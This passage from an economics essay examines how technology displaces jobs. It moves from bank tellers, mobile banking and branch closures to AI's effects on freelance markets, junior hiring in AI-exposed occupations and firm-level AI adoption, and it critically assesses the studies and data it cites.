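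Narayanan and colleagues studied which branches banks close by comparing branches of the same bank in the same year, so a crisis or merger that affected the whole bank cannot explain the differences. They used residents' age, income, education and share ownership to estimate how readily local customers would move their money for a better interest rate. In the most recent period, banks closed about 5 percent of branches a year in the areas where customers were most willing to move their money and less than 2 percent where they were least willing. The more willing customers also use digital banking most and visit branches least. This fits Oks's account, but makes it hard to tell whether banks closed the branches because few people came or because the deposits earned little.

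The spread of third-generation (3G) mobile networks provides a more direct test because they reached US counties at different times. *Bank Competition Amid Digital Disruption* (Jiang, Yu and Zhang, 2022) found that the number of branches fell by 1.4 percent once 3G covered a whole county. Counties with more people under 55 had over twice as many closures as the others. The banks that had relied least on branches cut their branch networks by 4 percent.

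Phone companies might have built 3G first in places where banks were about to close branches anyway. Jiang and colleagues' results held when they used lightning strikes to account for this. Lightning makes networks more expensive to maintain, so it slowed construction in some areas for reasons unrelated to banking.

The study is good evidence that mobile access leads banks to close branches, but its figure of 1.4 percent is small next to the national decline of 16 to 22 percent. A comparison between counties misses changes that happened everywhere at once, such as a bank redesigning its whole network around an app. It also misses the effects of the faster networks and better apps that came later. The study covers branches, not tellers, and it is still unknown how much of the fall in teller employment is due to mobile banking.

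Of the rival explanations, online banking on computers is the hardest to separate from phones. A reader of Oks's essay pointed out that it was already widespread in 2005. The number of branches kept growing for another five years, which suggests that computers alone did not remove the need for them. One reason may be that customers still had to deposit paper cheques in person. According to Brookings, the Check 21 Act of 2003 helped make it possible to deposit a cheque by phone. Home computers may have begun to reduce the need for branches, and phones may have removed what need remained.

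Banks' own records could distinguish these explanations if researchers had dated counts of visits, transactions and teller hours for each branch:

| Explanation | What the records should show |
|---|---|
| Mobile banking | Visits fall after a bank introduces phone deposits, and teller hours fall later |
| Better machines in the branch | Visits stay level while teller time per visit falls |
| Online banking on computers | Visits fall before smartphones arrive, first where home internet came early |
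| The 2008 crisis | The weakest banks close the most branches, then slow down as they recover |
| Mergers | Closures cluster where the merging banks had neighbouring branches, and the surviving branches get busier |

### Telephone operators and travel agents

Telephone operators lost their jobs to automatic switches, which took over the work of connecting calls. Callers still needed this service, but the automated share of the work, *a*, came close to 1, so no growth in calls could have saved the jobs.

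Operators are therefore a counterexample to Oks's general claim that new ways of doing things displace workers but task automation does not. His claim holds better where part of the work is hard to automate. When companies installed automated phone systems, they needed fewer switchboard operators but, as Bessen notes, hired more receptionists, who took over the work of dealing with people.

Travel agents are a mixed case. Online booking sites took over the agent's search for flights and hotels, which is task automation. But travellers used the sites themselves, so agencies lost the whole sale, including the advice that the sites could not give. The number of agents has fallen steeply since the dot-com years, but the fall alone does not show how much was due to online booking and how much to other changes, such as airlines cutting agents' commissions.

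Changes in the occupation's output help distinguish the two kinds of loss. If automation has passed the crossover, the service is cheaper and customers usually buy more of it, but each unit takes so little labour that employment falls anyway. If customers are bypassing the job, they buy less of the service even though its price has not risen. Telephone calls multiplied as operators disappeared, whereas visits to bank branches fell along with the number of tellers. Travel agents are again an intermediate case, because people kept travelling but bought fewer trips through agencies.

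### Why task measures miss a bypassed job

An occupation can be far from its crossover and still lose most of its jobs. In the earlier example, with a demand elasticity, ε, of 2 and machines that cost a fifth as much as labour, employment is 17 percent above its starting level when *a* is 0.25, and automation keeps adding jobs until *a* reaches 0.75. If a rival service takes half the customers at every price when *a* is 0.25, employment drops to 41 percent below its starting level.

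The crossover is still at 0.75, because the remaining customers respond to price as before. Further automation would add jobs, but it would bring employment back to at most 78 percent of its starting level.

In practice the crossover probably moves as well, because the customers who leave are often the ones who respond most to price. Jiang and colleagues found that after 3G arrived, the banks most reliant on branches paid less on deposits and charged more for loans. They attribute this to the banks' remaining customers, who valued branches and had fewer to choose from. If ε falls from 2 to 1.5 in the example, the crossover moves from 0.75 to 0.5. An adjacent technology can therefore cut jobs both by taking customers and by making automation less likely to bring in new ones.

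Cost data would not have given much warning either. Using a model fitted to their results, Jiang and colleagues estimate that 3G made digital banking 20 percent better for deposits and 59 percent better for loans, as judged by young customers, while banks' marginal costs fell by less than 1 percent. The calculations in the previous sections start from a fall in the cost of the occupation's own service, so they would have shown almost no change.

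Exposure measures also miss technologies that remove the need for a job. *Technology and Labor Markets* (Schmidt, Seegmiller and colleagues, 2025) estimates how exposed an occupation is to new technology by comparing the text of patents with descriptions of the occupation's tasks. This works well for a switch that connects calls, because connecting calls is the operator's task. But a patent for a touchscreen or a faster mobile network has little in common with a description of counting cash, so the inventions that did most to reduce branch visits would hardly raise a teller's score. AI exposure scores also start from the worker's tasks, and they don't measure whether customers will still want those tasks done.

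Official forecasters saw electronic banking coming but misjudged its effect. *Tellers*, an entry in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' occupational handbook, projected growth from 608,000 jobs in 2006 to 689,000 in 2016. The Bureau noted that electronic banking was spreading rapidly and would reduce the need for tellers "in the long run", but expected new branches and longer opening hours to matter more until then. Full-time employment fell by 24 percent over those ten years.

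The Bureau's projection for 2010 to 2020 mentioned mobile banking but still expected teller employment to rise by 1 percent. Full-time teller employment fell by about a third. The Bureau projected large losses only after years of decline, with a fall of 12 percent for 2018 to 2028 and 17 percent for 2020 to 2030. Its latest projection is a 13 percent fall between 2025 and 2035. Knowing that mobile banking might replace branch visits was evidently not enough to forecast when customers would switch.

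Customers can switch to an app quickly because they only have to install it, while a bank that replaces tellers with machines has to buy them, rebuild branches and retrain staff. Branch closures can then speed up the switch. The Chicago Fed found that when a branch is 10 percent farther away, people visit it about 14 percent less often. When a branch closes, some of its customers therefore go to the next branch and others use their phones instead, although the effect will be small where the next branch is nearby.

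### Which parts of the argument apply to AI

Oks applies the teller example to AI. He expects disappointing productivity gains and little displacement if AI is used as a "drop-in remote worker" that takes over an existing job, which is how many people in the industry imagine it. His reason is that jobs and workflows designed around people leave many gaps that only people can fill. He expects larger job losses when companies build new ways of working around AI, up to firms that run without human staff. Schickling (2026), in *Vanguard Chief Economist*, also uses the comparison and describes AI as "still in an ATM phase".

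This is mostly conjecture. The teller case shows that a job can survive one technology and then lose its purpose when customers switch to another, but it doesn't show that AI will follow the same sequence. The evidence is stronger for some ways of bypassing a job than for others.

The best-documented case is customers doing the work themselves. Some clients now use ChatGPT for work they used to commission from freelancers, much as travellers use booking sites instead of travel agents. Freelancers may be unable to win these clients back by automating their own work. In a hypothetical case, a client pays a consultant $200 for a report and spends an hour, worth $50, explaining what it should cover. With an AI tool, the client can write an adequate report in two hours, which is $100 of time. If the consultant adopts the same tool and halves the fee, the client still spends $150 in money and time.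 Hiring the consultant would be cheaper only if the fee fell below $50.

The consultant's job is safer if mistakes are expensive or the client cannot judge whether the report is adequate, because the fee then also pays for someone who can recognise an error and take responsibility for it. Self-service is therefore more likely to replace professionals in routine work, as it did with simple bookings and deposits, and to leave them the work for which customers most want a person.

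A second possibility is that software acting for one party deals directly with software acting for another. Suppose a purchasing clerk requests quotes, compares them and chases late orders by email. The clerk would have fewer tasks if AI wrote the emails, but nobody would need the emails if the buyer's and supplier's systems settled prices and delivery dates directly. This remains speculative for AI agents, but simpler systems have already had such effects. When employers began paying wages directly into bank accounts, workers no longer had a pay cheque to take to a teller. The Bureau of Labor Statistics listed direct deposit among the reasons for fewer teller transactions in its projection for 2006 to 2016.

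Companies can also redesign a product so that a step disappears. Shops once needed a bank branch nearby because they took most payments in cash and had to store it safely. Narayanan and colleagues point out that electronic payments have reduced that need. There were fewer banknotes to count, so the change didn't depend on better counting machines. An AI equivalent might be software that repairs its own faults before the customer notices them, which would reduce the number of support calls however well AI answers the phone. How far companies will do this is also conjecture.

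AI could cut jobs sooner than the banking technologies did. Cash machines had been spreading for more than thirty years before customers could bank on their phones, so teller jobs had a long time to grow in between. A language model can be sold to an accounting firm and its clients in the same month. The firm's costs may then fall just as some clients stop needing the firm, so a lower price would attract fewer customers.

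## The inflection-point hypothesis and its test on freelance markets

If AI lowers a worker's costs and also lets clients do the work themselves, the number of jobs can rise at first and then fall. Qiao, Rui and Xiong (2023), in *AI and Jobs: Has the Inflection Point Arrived?*, call the turning point an occupation's inflection point. Their paper is the most direct statement of this pattern for AI, and they tested it on freelancers on an online platform.

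Freelance markets should react early, because clients buy one short project at a time and can stop buying without dismissing anyone. Conventional employment statistics may miss these early effects, according to Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer?*

### How the model produces a turning point

In the model, *n* freelancers offer the same service. Each decides how many jobs to take, knowing that the price falls as freelancers offer to do more jobs in total (economists call this Cournot competition). AI does a share *a* of each job, which cuts the freelancer's cost per job from *c* to (1 − *a*)*c*. Clients pay a price of

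*p* = *S*(*a*) − *bQ*

where *Q* is the total number of jobs and *b* is how much the price has to fall to sell one more. *S*(*a*), the market potential, is the price at which the last client would stop buying. It falls as *a* rises, because more clients use AI instead of hiring a freelancer. The number of jobs is then

*Q* = [*n* / (*n* + 1)] × [*S*(*a*) − (1 − *a*)*c*] / *b*

As *a* rises, the cost of a job falls at the rate *c* and the market potential falls at the rate −*S*′(*a*). The number of jobs grows as long as cost falls faster than market potential. The inflection point is where the two rates are equal, or *S*′(*a*) + *c* = 0.

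Qiao and colleagues assume that *S*(*a*) is concave, meaning it falls slowly at first and then faster. They expect adoption to speed up as satisfied clients recommend AI, know-how spreads and companies develop specialised software.

Suppose *c* = 1 and *S*(*a*) = 3 − *a*². The slope of *S* is −2*a*, so the inflection point is at *a* = 0.5. The table compares this with *S*(*a*) = 3 − 2*a* + *a*², where the market potential falls by the same total amount but fastest at the start. To calculate hours, suppose that a freelancer's only cost is time, so each job takes 1 − *a* times as long as before. All columns except the first start at 100.

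| *a* | Jobs, slow start | Hours, slow start | Jobs, fast start | Hours, fast start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.25 | 109 | 82 | 91 | 68 |
| 0.5 | 112.5 | 56 | 87.5 | 44 |
| 0.75 | 109 | 27 | 91 | 23 |
| 1 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

If clients leave quickly at first, the number of jobs falls and then recovers, the reverse of what Qiao and colleagues predict. The predicted order therefore depends on the assumed shape of *S*(*a*). Their reasons for that shape are plausible, but so is the alternative, in which clients who need a simple product description leave as soon as a chatbot is usable and those who need someone to answer for mistakes stay much longer. The model also rules out new demand created by AI, such as requests to build chatbots, because *S*(*a*) can only fall.

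The model's inflection point also differs from the point at which employment starts to fall, because it is based on the number of jobs and not on how long they take. In the slow-start case, the number of jobs rises until *a* reaches 0.5, but total hours fall from the start. At *a* = 0.5, each freelancer makes 27 percent more profit and works 44 percent fewer hours. If freelancers went back to their old hours, the work would require 44 percent fewer of them.

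Hours fall from the start because demand is too inelastic. With many competing freelancers, the price begins close to cost, where the demand elasticity, ε, is 0.5. If a job cost 2 instead of 1, ε would start at 2. Total hours would then grow until *a* reached about 0.18, and the number of jobs would grow until AI did everything. In this model, hours always start falling before jobs do.

Refusing to use AI does not protect a freelancer from the fall in demand, because clients would leave anyway and the freelancer's costs would stay high. *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026) reports interviews with 30 freelancers in Bangladesh, of whom 21 used AI in their work and 16 said it was replacing tasks, jobs or demand for freelancers. Thirteen were in both groups. One, a student who builds websites, estimated that she no longer wrote 40 percent of her code herself.

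### Translators and web developers after ChatGPT

Qiao and colleagues collected work histories from thirteen markets on a platform that serves more than 180 countries. They compared May to October 2022 with January to October 2023, leaving out the two months around ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022. Their control was construction design, where ChatGPT could do little of the work. They matched freelancers in each market with construction designers who had similar experience, prices and ratings, then compared the changes in the two groups' work, a method called difference-in-differences.

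By their estimates, translators accepted 9.0 percent fewer translation jobs a month after the release and earned 29.7 percent less from them. Web developers accepted 6.4 percent more web development jobs and earned 66.5 percent more. Among the other eleven markets, writing and language tutoring both lost jobs, while the other nine, including financial planning, contract law and photography, gained them.

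These changes are per freelancer and cover only people who were already on the platform. A market could grow while its existing freelancers lost work to newcomers, so Qiao and colleagues also counted all completed hires in the eleven additional markets. Hires fell by 24 percent in writing and 18 percent in language tutoring, and rose in the other nine. The platform's search limits prevented a full count for translation and web development, the two best-known cases, so the evidence does not show whether those markets as a whole shrank or grew.

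The earnings figures are hard to reconcile with the model, in which the price per job falls whenever AI improves, so earnings cannot grow faster than the number of jobs. Web developers' estimated earnings grew ten times as fast as their number of jobs.

Much of this gap probably comes from how Qiao and colleagues handled months without work. About four-fifths of the monthly records in the full web development data show no job. The researchers used logarithms to calculate percentage changes, and zero has no logarithm, so they must have added a small number to each value first. If they added 1, going from no income to one $500 job raises the logarithm by 6.2, while going from $500 to $1,000 raises it by only 0.7. The estimate then mostly reflects how many developers found any work that month, so it does not mean that a typical developer's income rose by two-thirds.

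The job counts have a similar problem. If Qiao and colleagues added 1 to these counts as well, the 9.0 and 6.4 percent figures are changes in "jobs plus one". Since the average freelancer in these markets accepted fewer than one job every two months, the percentage changes in jobs themselves were probably larger.

Another method of constructing the comparison group produced smaller effects in the same directions. Translators' jobs fell by 5.4 percent and their earnings by 15.5 percent, while web developers' jobs rose by 3.9 percent and their earnings by 23 percent.

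The use of construction design as the control group raises a further doubt. Photographers had the largest gain, at 24 percent, although ChatGPT could do very little of their work in 2023. One possible explanation is that construction design was losing work for reasons unrelated to AI, such as less building. Because all thirteen estimates use the same control, this loss would make every other market look better than it was. Web development might then not have grown at all, and translation would have lost more than estimated. Before ChatGPT's release, jobs in both markets followed a similar path to those in construction design, but this does not rule out a separate shock in 2023. The finding that translators did worse than web developers is much safer, because it depends less on what happened to construction designers.

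More experienced translators lost a larger share of their work. Those with an above-median number of past jobs lost about 14 percent of their monthly jobs, compared with 4 percent for the rest. Qiao and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT translates so well that experience has lost much of its value, or that experienced translators saw the threat and left. *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization* (Siddiq and Zhang, 2026), a later study of contracts on the large freelance platform Upwork, fits the first explanation. It found that in the job categories most exposed to AI, freelancers' skills and backgrounds became less useful for predicting whom clients wanted after ChatGPT's release, while hourly rates became more useful.

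### The test with two versions of ChatGPT

Testing whether a market passed from gains to losses requires at least two improvements in AI, since one can show only that some markets gained and others lost. Qiao and colleagues therefore separated the effect of the original ChatGPT, based on GPT-3.5, from the additional effect of GPT-4, released on 14 March 2023. If their hypothesis is right, markets that lost work after the first release should have lost more after the second, while markets that gained at first could have either kept gaining or started to lose work.

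The table shows their estimates for eight of the markets. The numbers are changes in the logarithm of jobs per freelancer, so −0.032 is a fall of about 3 percent. In the last column, an estimate is significant at the 5 percent level if chance alone would produce a result at least as large less than 5 percent of the time.

| Market | Effect of GPT-3.5 | Added effect of GPT-4 | Significance of added effect |
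|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | −0.074 | −0.025 | 10% level |
| Business writing | −0.045 | −0.043 | 1% level |
| Language tutoring | −0.037 | −0.044 | not significant |
| Information security | +0.106 | −0.064 | 10% level |
| Financial planning | +0.100 | −0.032 | 10% level |
| Community management | +0.110 | −0.023 | not significant |
| Contract law | +0.126 | −0.005 | not significant |
| Web development | +0.061 | +0.001 | not significant |

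Qiao and colleagues conclude that information security, financial planning, community management and contract law crossed their inflection points between the two releases. But none of these four reversals is significant at the 5 percent level, and the one in contract law is close to zero. None of the corresponding falls in earnings is significant either.

Even if the reversals are real, all four markets still had more jobs per freelancer, relative to construction design, than before ChatGPT. In financial planning, the two effects add up to a gain of about 7 percent. That market would therefore be past the crossover in jobs but not the break-even point.

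Seasonal demand could have produced the same pattern. Between the two releases, the data cover only January, February and part of March, and the period before ChatGPT runs from May to October. A market that is busy at the start of every year, as financial planning may be, would appear to gain from GPT-3.5 and then lose from GPT-4. The comparison with construction design removes only the seasonal changes that both markets share.

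No market first lost work and then gained it, which the paper also treats as support for the hypothesis. Only the three markets that lost work after the first release could have contradicted the hypothesis in this way. If a coin toss decided the sign of each market's second effect, all three would still lose work again one time in eight. For the six markets with two positive estimates, including web development, the estimates don't show whether a reversal comes later.

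Qiao and colleagues acknowledge that their hypothesis "falls short of predicting anything quantitative". The version published in the *Journal of Management Information Systems* in 2026 still describes the two ChatGPT releases as reinforcing the hypothesis.

### Whether web development has turned since 2023

Early studies disagreed about programming. Zhu (2024) reports that a study of freelance job posts by Demirci and others found that writing jobs fell by 30 percent after ChatGPT and coding jobs by 20 percent. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) reports that the same study compared writing and coding with more manual work and found a combined fall of 21 percent. Demirci and others measured the jobs that clients advertised, while Qiao and colleagues measured the jobs that existing freelancers accepted, and the two studies used different controls. The early gain in web development may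 therefore not have been a gain in demand.

The disagreement may also come from treating programming as one kind of work. The University of Copenhagen's *AI creates new winners and losers in the labour market* describes a study by Ole Teutloff and others in which demand for simple programming, translation and copywriting fell. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* adds that the steepest falls were in short-term jobs. Demand for skilled machine-learning programmers rose, but beginners in the field lost work.

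Studies of freelance writing agree that work fell but disagree on how much. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) reports that Hui, Reshef and Zhou found a fall of only 2 percent in monthly jobs per freelancer and 5 percent in earnings. Job posts and jobs per freelancer can fall by very different amounts if freelancers leave or look for work elsewhere, and some did withdraw from their platform.

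In mid-2025, Upwork's researchers found that "vibe coding", in which people with no programming skills get AI to write software, was creating work for freelancers who knew the tools (Axios, *AI job substitution is real, but narrow, per new study*, 2025). Upwork also claims in *In-Demand Skills 2026* that vibe coding has not replaced the need to hire web designers and developers. Upwork has a commercial interest in this conclusion, and a list of the skills clients request most cannot show whether requests for those skills have fallen.

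More recent data point to a decline in web development. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026), a joint report by OpenAI and Upwork, compares job posts in the first half of 2025 with those in the first half of 2026. Web development's share of all Upwork posts fell by 1.98 percentage points, more than that of any other kind of work. The total number of posts was also falling. Ovcharenko (2026), in *The Upwork market in Q2 2026*, counted 448,118 posts between April and June 2026, 27 percent fewer than in the third quarter of 2025. The number of web development posts therefore almost certainly fell.

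Ovcharenko's company sells software for bidding on Upwork jobs, which is a reason for some caution about his figures. He also groups web development with mobile and other software work. That category lost about 24,500 job posts between the first and second quarters of 2026, a third of the platform's total loss.

But in the comparison by Chin and colleagues, mobile development's share of Upwork posts rose by 2.27 percentage points, from about 5.5 to 7.8 percent, which was more than web development lost. That increase would have kept the number of mobile posts roughly level even if the whole market had shrunk by a quarter. Software testing gained another 0.58 points. A general loss of demand for programmers would not explain these gains. Clients may have wanted apps instead of websites, or AI may have made websites easy enough to build without a freelancer while apps still needed one.

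The report offers some support for the idea that clients leave when they can use AI themselves. Chin and colleagues compared each activity's share of ChatGPT use with its original share of Upwork posts. Activities with a larger share in ChatGPT tended to lose share on Upwork, while those with a smaller share tended to gain. Between early 2023 and late 2025, 43 of 63 kinds of work fit this pattern. Posts for content writing, for example, fell more than twice as fast as posts overall.

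Web development fits this explanation less well, because it accounted for only 0.46 percent of the sampled ChatGPT conversations. However, the sample covers only consumer ChatGPT accounts, so it misses clients who used website builders or coding agents from other companies. Chin and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the changes.

The fall in posts has several other possible causes. All twelve of Upwork's broad categories shrank in the second quarter of 2026. Posts by French clients fell 31 percent while those by Pakistani clients rose 6 percent, which Ovcharenko considers better evidence of economic trouble in rich countries than of AI. Upwork's management blamed both the automation of simpler work and changes in Google Search that brought in fewer clients, according to StockStory's *5 Insightful Analyst Questions From Upwork’s Q2 Earnings Call* (2026). Clients have also been able to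 start hiring from inside ChatGPT since April 2026, and a count of public posts might miss some of that work.

Fixed-price jobs above $5,000 fell by 18.8 percent in the second quarter, while those below $100 fell by 12.2 percent. These figures do not fit well with the management's explanation that AI is mainly taking over simple jobs, because the cheapest posts should then have fallen most. However, price is only a rough measure of difficulty.

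Posts are also an incomplete measure of the work available. Hourly contracts for AI-related jobs involved about 41 percent more hours in their first 90 days than other contracts of the same kind and month, according to Chin and colleagues. Upwork (2026) reported that spending per contract in the third quarter of 2026 was 9 percent higher than a year earlier. Spending on freelancers with AI skills grew by 55 percent to $112 million, out of total spending of $914 million. If fewer but larger projects are replacing many small ones, the fall in posts overstates the fall in hours.

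The number of web development posts on Upwork has therefore probably started to fall, as the inflection-point hypothesis predicts, but it is not clear that AI caused the decline or that total hours have also fallen. To find out, researchers would need the web development hours that clients paid for from 2022 to 2026, and a control that was not losing work for other reasons. Even these records would leave out sites that companies' own employees now build with AI, which may include work that once went to freelancers.

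## What payroll and firm records show for AI-exposed occupations

Most white-collar workers are employees, not freelancers, so the best evidence about their jobs comes from payroll and firm records. These records show that employers have been hiring fewer young people in occupations exposed to AI. So far they show no comparable fall in total employment in those occupations, and it is still unclear how much of the decline in junior hiring is due to AI.

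### Young workers in US payroll data

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) is the source of the most widely cited figure. It uses records from ADP, the largest payroll software provider in the United States, and groups occupations into five levels of AI exposure. After late 2022, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by 16 percent in the most exposed occupations relative to the least exposed, controlling for shocks that affected a whole firm. Employment of experienced workers remained stable.

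The August 2026 revision of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) follows 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month at a fixed set of firms until June 2026, and uses a simpler measure. From November 2022, the number of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed of five groups of occupations and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. The exposed occupations therefore had 19 percent fewer young workers than if they had kept pace with the others (89 rather than 110 for every 100 at the start).

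By this measure, the shortfall was 15 percent in July 2025, so it grew by four percentage points in less than a year. The earlier figure of 16 percent came from a different method and is not comparable.

The shortfall overstates how many jobs disappeared, because young people who cannot find an exposed job may take a less exposed one. Of every 100 young workers in the sample, 57 were in the two most exposed groups in November 2022. Suppose five of those 57 had instead worked in less exposed occupations, with total employment unchanged. Exposed employment would be 9 percent lower and other employment 12 percent higher, a shortfall of 18 percent. In the sample, the total number of young workers actually fell by 1.9 percent.

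Employers reduced the number of young workers mainly by hiring fewer of them. Since 2022, the rate at which young workers leave or lose their jobs has fallen at least as much in the most exposed occupations as in the least exposed. Base pay has changed little in relation to exposure, though the records omit bonuses and shares, which matter most in well-paid exposed jobs.

The best evidence that AI played a part comes from data on how people use it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used conversations with Claude to distinguish occupations where AI mostly does tasks for people from those where it mostly helps people do them. A one-standard-deviation increase in automating use was associated with a fall in employment of about 10 percent at ages 22 to 25, but only 1 percent at ages 41 to 49. For the older group, more helping use was associated with employment growth of 2.4 percent.

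Across all ages, employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by about 4 percent, compared with 6 percent for the whole sample. The sample is a fixed set of firms that excludes those that closed, and its employment grew faster than in national statistics. The 4 percent growth is therefore weak evidence that exposed occupations are still growing nationally.

### How much of the decline could have other causes

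AI-exposed occupations differ from others in many ways that could affect young workers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested several of these differences by comparing the most and least exposed fifths of occupations, using firms in the data since 2018. The table shows the percentage-point gap in their employment growth from November 2022 to June 2026.

| Differences between occupations taken into account | Ages 22–25 | Ages 41–49 |
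|---|---|---|
| None | −17.9 | +3.1 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | +2.5 |
| Remote work, from job postings | −15.2 | +2.1 |
| Share of workers with a college degree | −9.1 | 0.0 |
| All three | −8.0 | +0.8 |

Adjusting for education makes the largest difference to the estimates. School closures during the pandemic may have left recent graduates less prepared, so employers might have hired fewer of them even without AI. But AI may be especially good at replacing the knowledge that colleges teach, in which case adjusting for education removes part of AI's own effect. Employment of young workers also weakened in exposed occupations with few graduates, such as clerical jobs, which poorer college preparation would not explain.

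With all three adjustments, the 95 percent confidence interval for young workers runs from a relative fall of about 19 points to a rise of 3 points, so these data alone cannot show whether AI caused most of the decline or none of it.

Interest rates are a plausible alternative explanation because the Federal Reserve began raising them in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release. A study by Iscenko and Curto Millet, described in Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning*, found that job postings in exposed occupations began to fall that year, before ChatGPT. Adjusting for sensitivity to interest rates barely changes the payroll results, but the measure of sensitivity comes from earlier rate changes and mainly reflects goods-producing industries, so it may miss the effect on software companies and other employers of office workers. The gap also kept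 widening after rates had stabilised and begun to fall, which is a better argument against interest rates as the main cause.

The pandemic hiring boom can explain only part of the decline. In the most exposed occupations, employment of young workers rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed until mid-2020, then fell by about 30. The fall had erased the earlier gain by late 2022, and relative employment then dropped about 17 points further. Leaving out technology firms, where over-hiring was most notorious, makes the decline only slightly smaller.

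Studies disagree on whether remote work explains the relationship between AI exposure and junior hiring. Remote work may make beginners less useful to employers because they have fewer chances to learn from colleagues. *Execution and Evaluation* cites work by Lambert and Schindler in which the relationship often disappeared once they accounted for remote work, but in the payroll data it mostly remains. Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they could and concluded that the difference probably comes from the data, since Lambert and Schindler used online profiles and job postings rather than payroll records.

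Some of the decline may also be part of a trend that began long before ChatGPT. *Execution and Evaluation* reports that white-collar occupations that mainly produce work, such as drafts and calculations, have grown more slowly since 2012 than those that mainly judge it, and that the gap did not widen noticeably after 2022. Meng and Chen (2026), in *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?*, find that young workers in exposed occupations also fell behind during and after the recessions of 2001 and 2008. When employers stop hiring for any reason, people who have just left college suffer most.

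National surveys show a smaller decline than the payroll data. Between 2022 and 2024, young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell 13 points behind the least exposed in the ADP sample, but only 2 points behind in the Census Bureau's American Community Survey. The two sources show similar gaps in professional, information and financial services, of 23 and 21 points. They differ in education, health and public administration, where the survey shows faster growth in exposed occupations. Changes in how the Census Bureau weights its survey may explain some of the difference. The payroll figures are a better guide to office industries than to the whole economy.

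The revision also weakens the result behind the original headline. Comparisons within the same firm still point to a decline, but the size and precision of the estimated decline now depend more on which firms the sample includes and how the researchers process the data. These comparisons matter because they rule out many other explanations, such as a fall in demand for a company's products.

AI probably accounts for some of the fall in junior hiring, because the fall has lasted so long and is concentrated where people use AI to automate tasks. But the 19 percent shortfall is not an estimate of AI's effect, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not present it as one.

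### Firms that adopted AI

Data on individual firms can show whether employment changes where employers use AI, rather than where they could use it. Denmark has particularly good records because its statistics office kept asking firms about AI when the EU survey dropped the question in 2022. *AI Adoption and Firm Size* (Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, 2026), a working paper from Denmark's central bank, combines the answers with monthly records of every wage payment in the country. It compares firms that first reported using AI in 2023 with non-users in the same industry.

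Because adopters and non-users differed from the start, Bonin and colleagues estimated each firm's growth trend from 2021 and 2022 and measured how far the firm later departed from it. Relative to non-users, adopters were 6 percent behind trend after two years and 11 percent behind by late 2025. A firm behind its trend may still be growing. For example, a firm with 50 employees at the end of 2022 and a growth trend of 5 percent a year would have 58 employees three years later if it stayed on trend, and 52 if it fell 11 percent behind.

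The whole effect came from adopters with fewer than 100 full-time-equivalent staff, where employment fell about 15 percent behind trend. Larger adopters stayed on trend but moved employment from exposed occupations to others. Among all adopters, employment fell 25 percent behind trend in exposed occupations and 7 percent behind in others. As in the US, firms hired less instead of dismissing more people, and wages were unaffected.

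Bonin and colleagues do not claim that adopting AI caused these differences. A firm that wants to limit its headcount may buy AI as part of the same plan. A trend based on 2021 and 2022 also reflects the recovery from the pandemic, so firms that grew unusually fast in those years would probably have slowed anyway. If those firms were also more likely to adopt AI, their slowdown would look like an effect of AI. Adopters and non-users were both close to trend before 2023, but this is only weak evidence against that problem because Bonin and colleagues estimated the trends from those same years.

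In other countries, companies that adopted generative AI seem to have grown. *How Does AI Change Labor Demand?* (Chandar and Klein Teeselink, 2026) analyses 1.25 billion job postings and 154 million employment records from 41 countries. It identifies adopters from job advertisements involving generative AI, then compares their foreign affiliates with similar affiliates of other companies. An affiliate's local market is less likely to have influenced an adoption decision made elsewhere in the company, although the company may have changed other things at the same time.

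According to Business Standard's *AI adoption driving hiring, but mostly for senior-level roles* (2026), senior employment at firms that adopted AI rose by 6.7 percent over five years, while junior employment fell by 3 percent. The junior share of the workforce fell by 1.9 percentage points, mostly because senior employment grew. Overall employment also appears to have grown modestly, but Chandar and Klein Teeselink call the evidence suggestive.

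Their model divides the change in demand for each group of workers into two parts:

change in employment ≈ firm-wide productivity effect + change in the group's task content

The productivity effect is the same for everyone in the firm and corresponds to the scale effect, except that sales a firm takes from its competitors add no jobs to the occupation as a whole. The change in task content differs between groups and corresponds to the net of the displacement and new-task effects. It is negative if AI takes over more of a group's work than it adds in new tasks.

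Suppose AI caused both employment changes. If the productivity effect was 2 percent, task content would have reduced junior employment by 5 percent and raised senior employment by 4.7 percent. If the productivity effect was 6 percent, task content would have reduced junior employment by 9 percent and raised senior employment by only 0.7 percent. The employment changes alone determine only the difference between the task-content effects on the two groups, so the size of each effect depends on the model's assumptions.

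US data on individual careers also show a decline in junior jobs. Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, used the résumés of 65 million workers at more than 280,000 firms. They classed a firm as an adopter if it had advertised for people to integrate generative AI into its business. Within six quarters of early 2023, junior employment at adopters had fallen by about 9 percent relative to other firms, again because of slower hiring, as *Execution and Evaluation* reports. Senior employment showed no break.

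These studies agree much more on junior workers than on total employment. Firm size may explain part of the disagreement. Foreign affiliates belong to multinational companies, which are usually large, and the large Danish adopters did not shrink either. A large company can move people to other work and may more easily use its savings to win new customers. Small Danish firms may also have cut hiring before AI brought them any extra sales, since about half of all adopters said AI had not yet been profitable.

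### What studies that find no effect can rule out

Many studies find no clear fall in employment in exposed occupations. TechForge (2026) describes a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in four countries in which over 90 percent of firms reported that AI had not affected their headcount in the previous three years. But a manager who left a junior position vacant might not attribute that to AI, and few firms had used generative AI by the start of that period.

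A study that finds no statistically significant effect may be too imprecise to detect one. Meng and Chen calculated how large a job loss could have gone undetected in two comparisons of more and less exposed occupations, one from the Budget Lab at Yale University and one by Bharat Chandar. They re-estimated both comparisons using data from the Current Population Survey.

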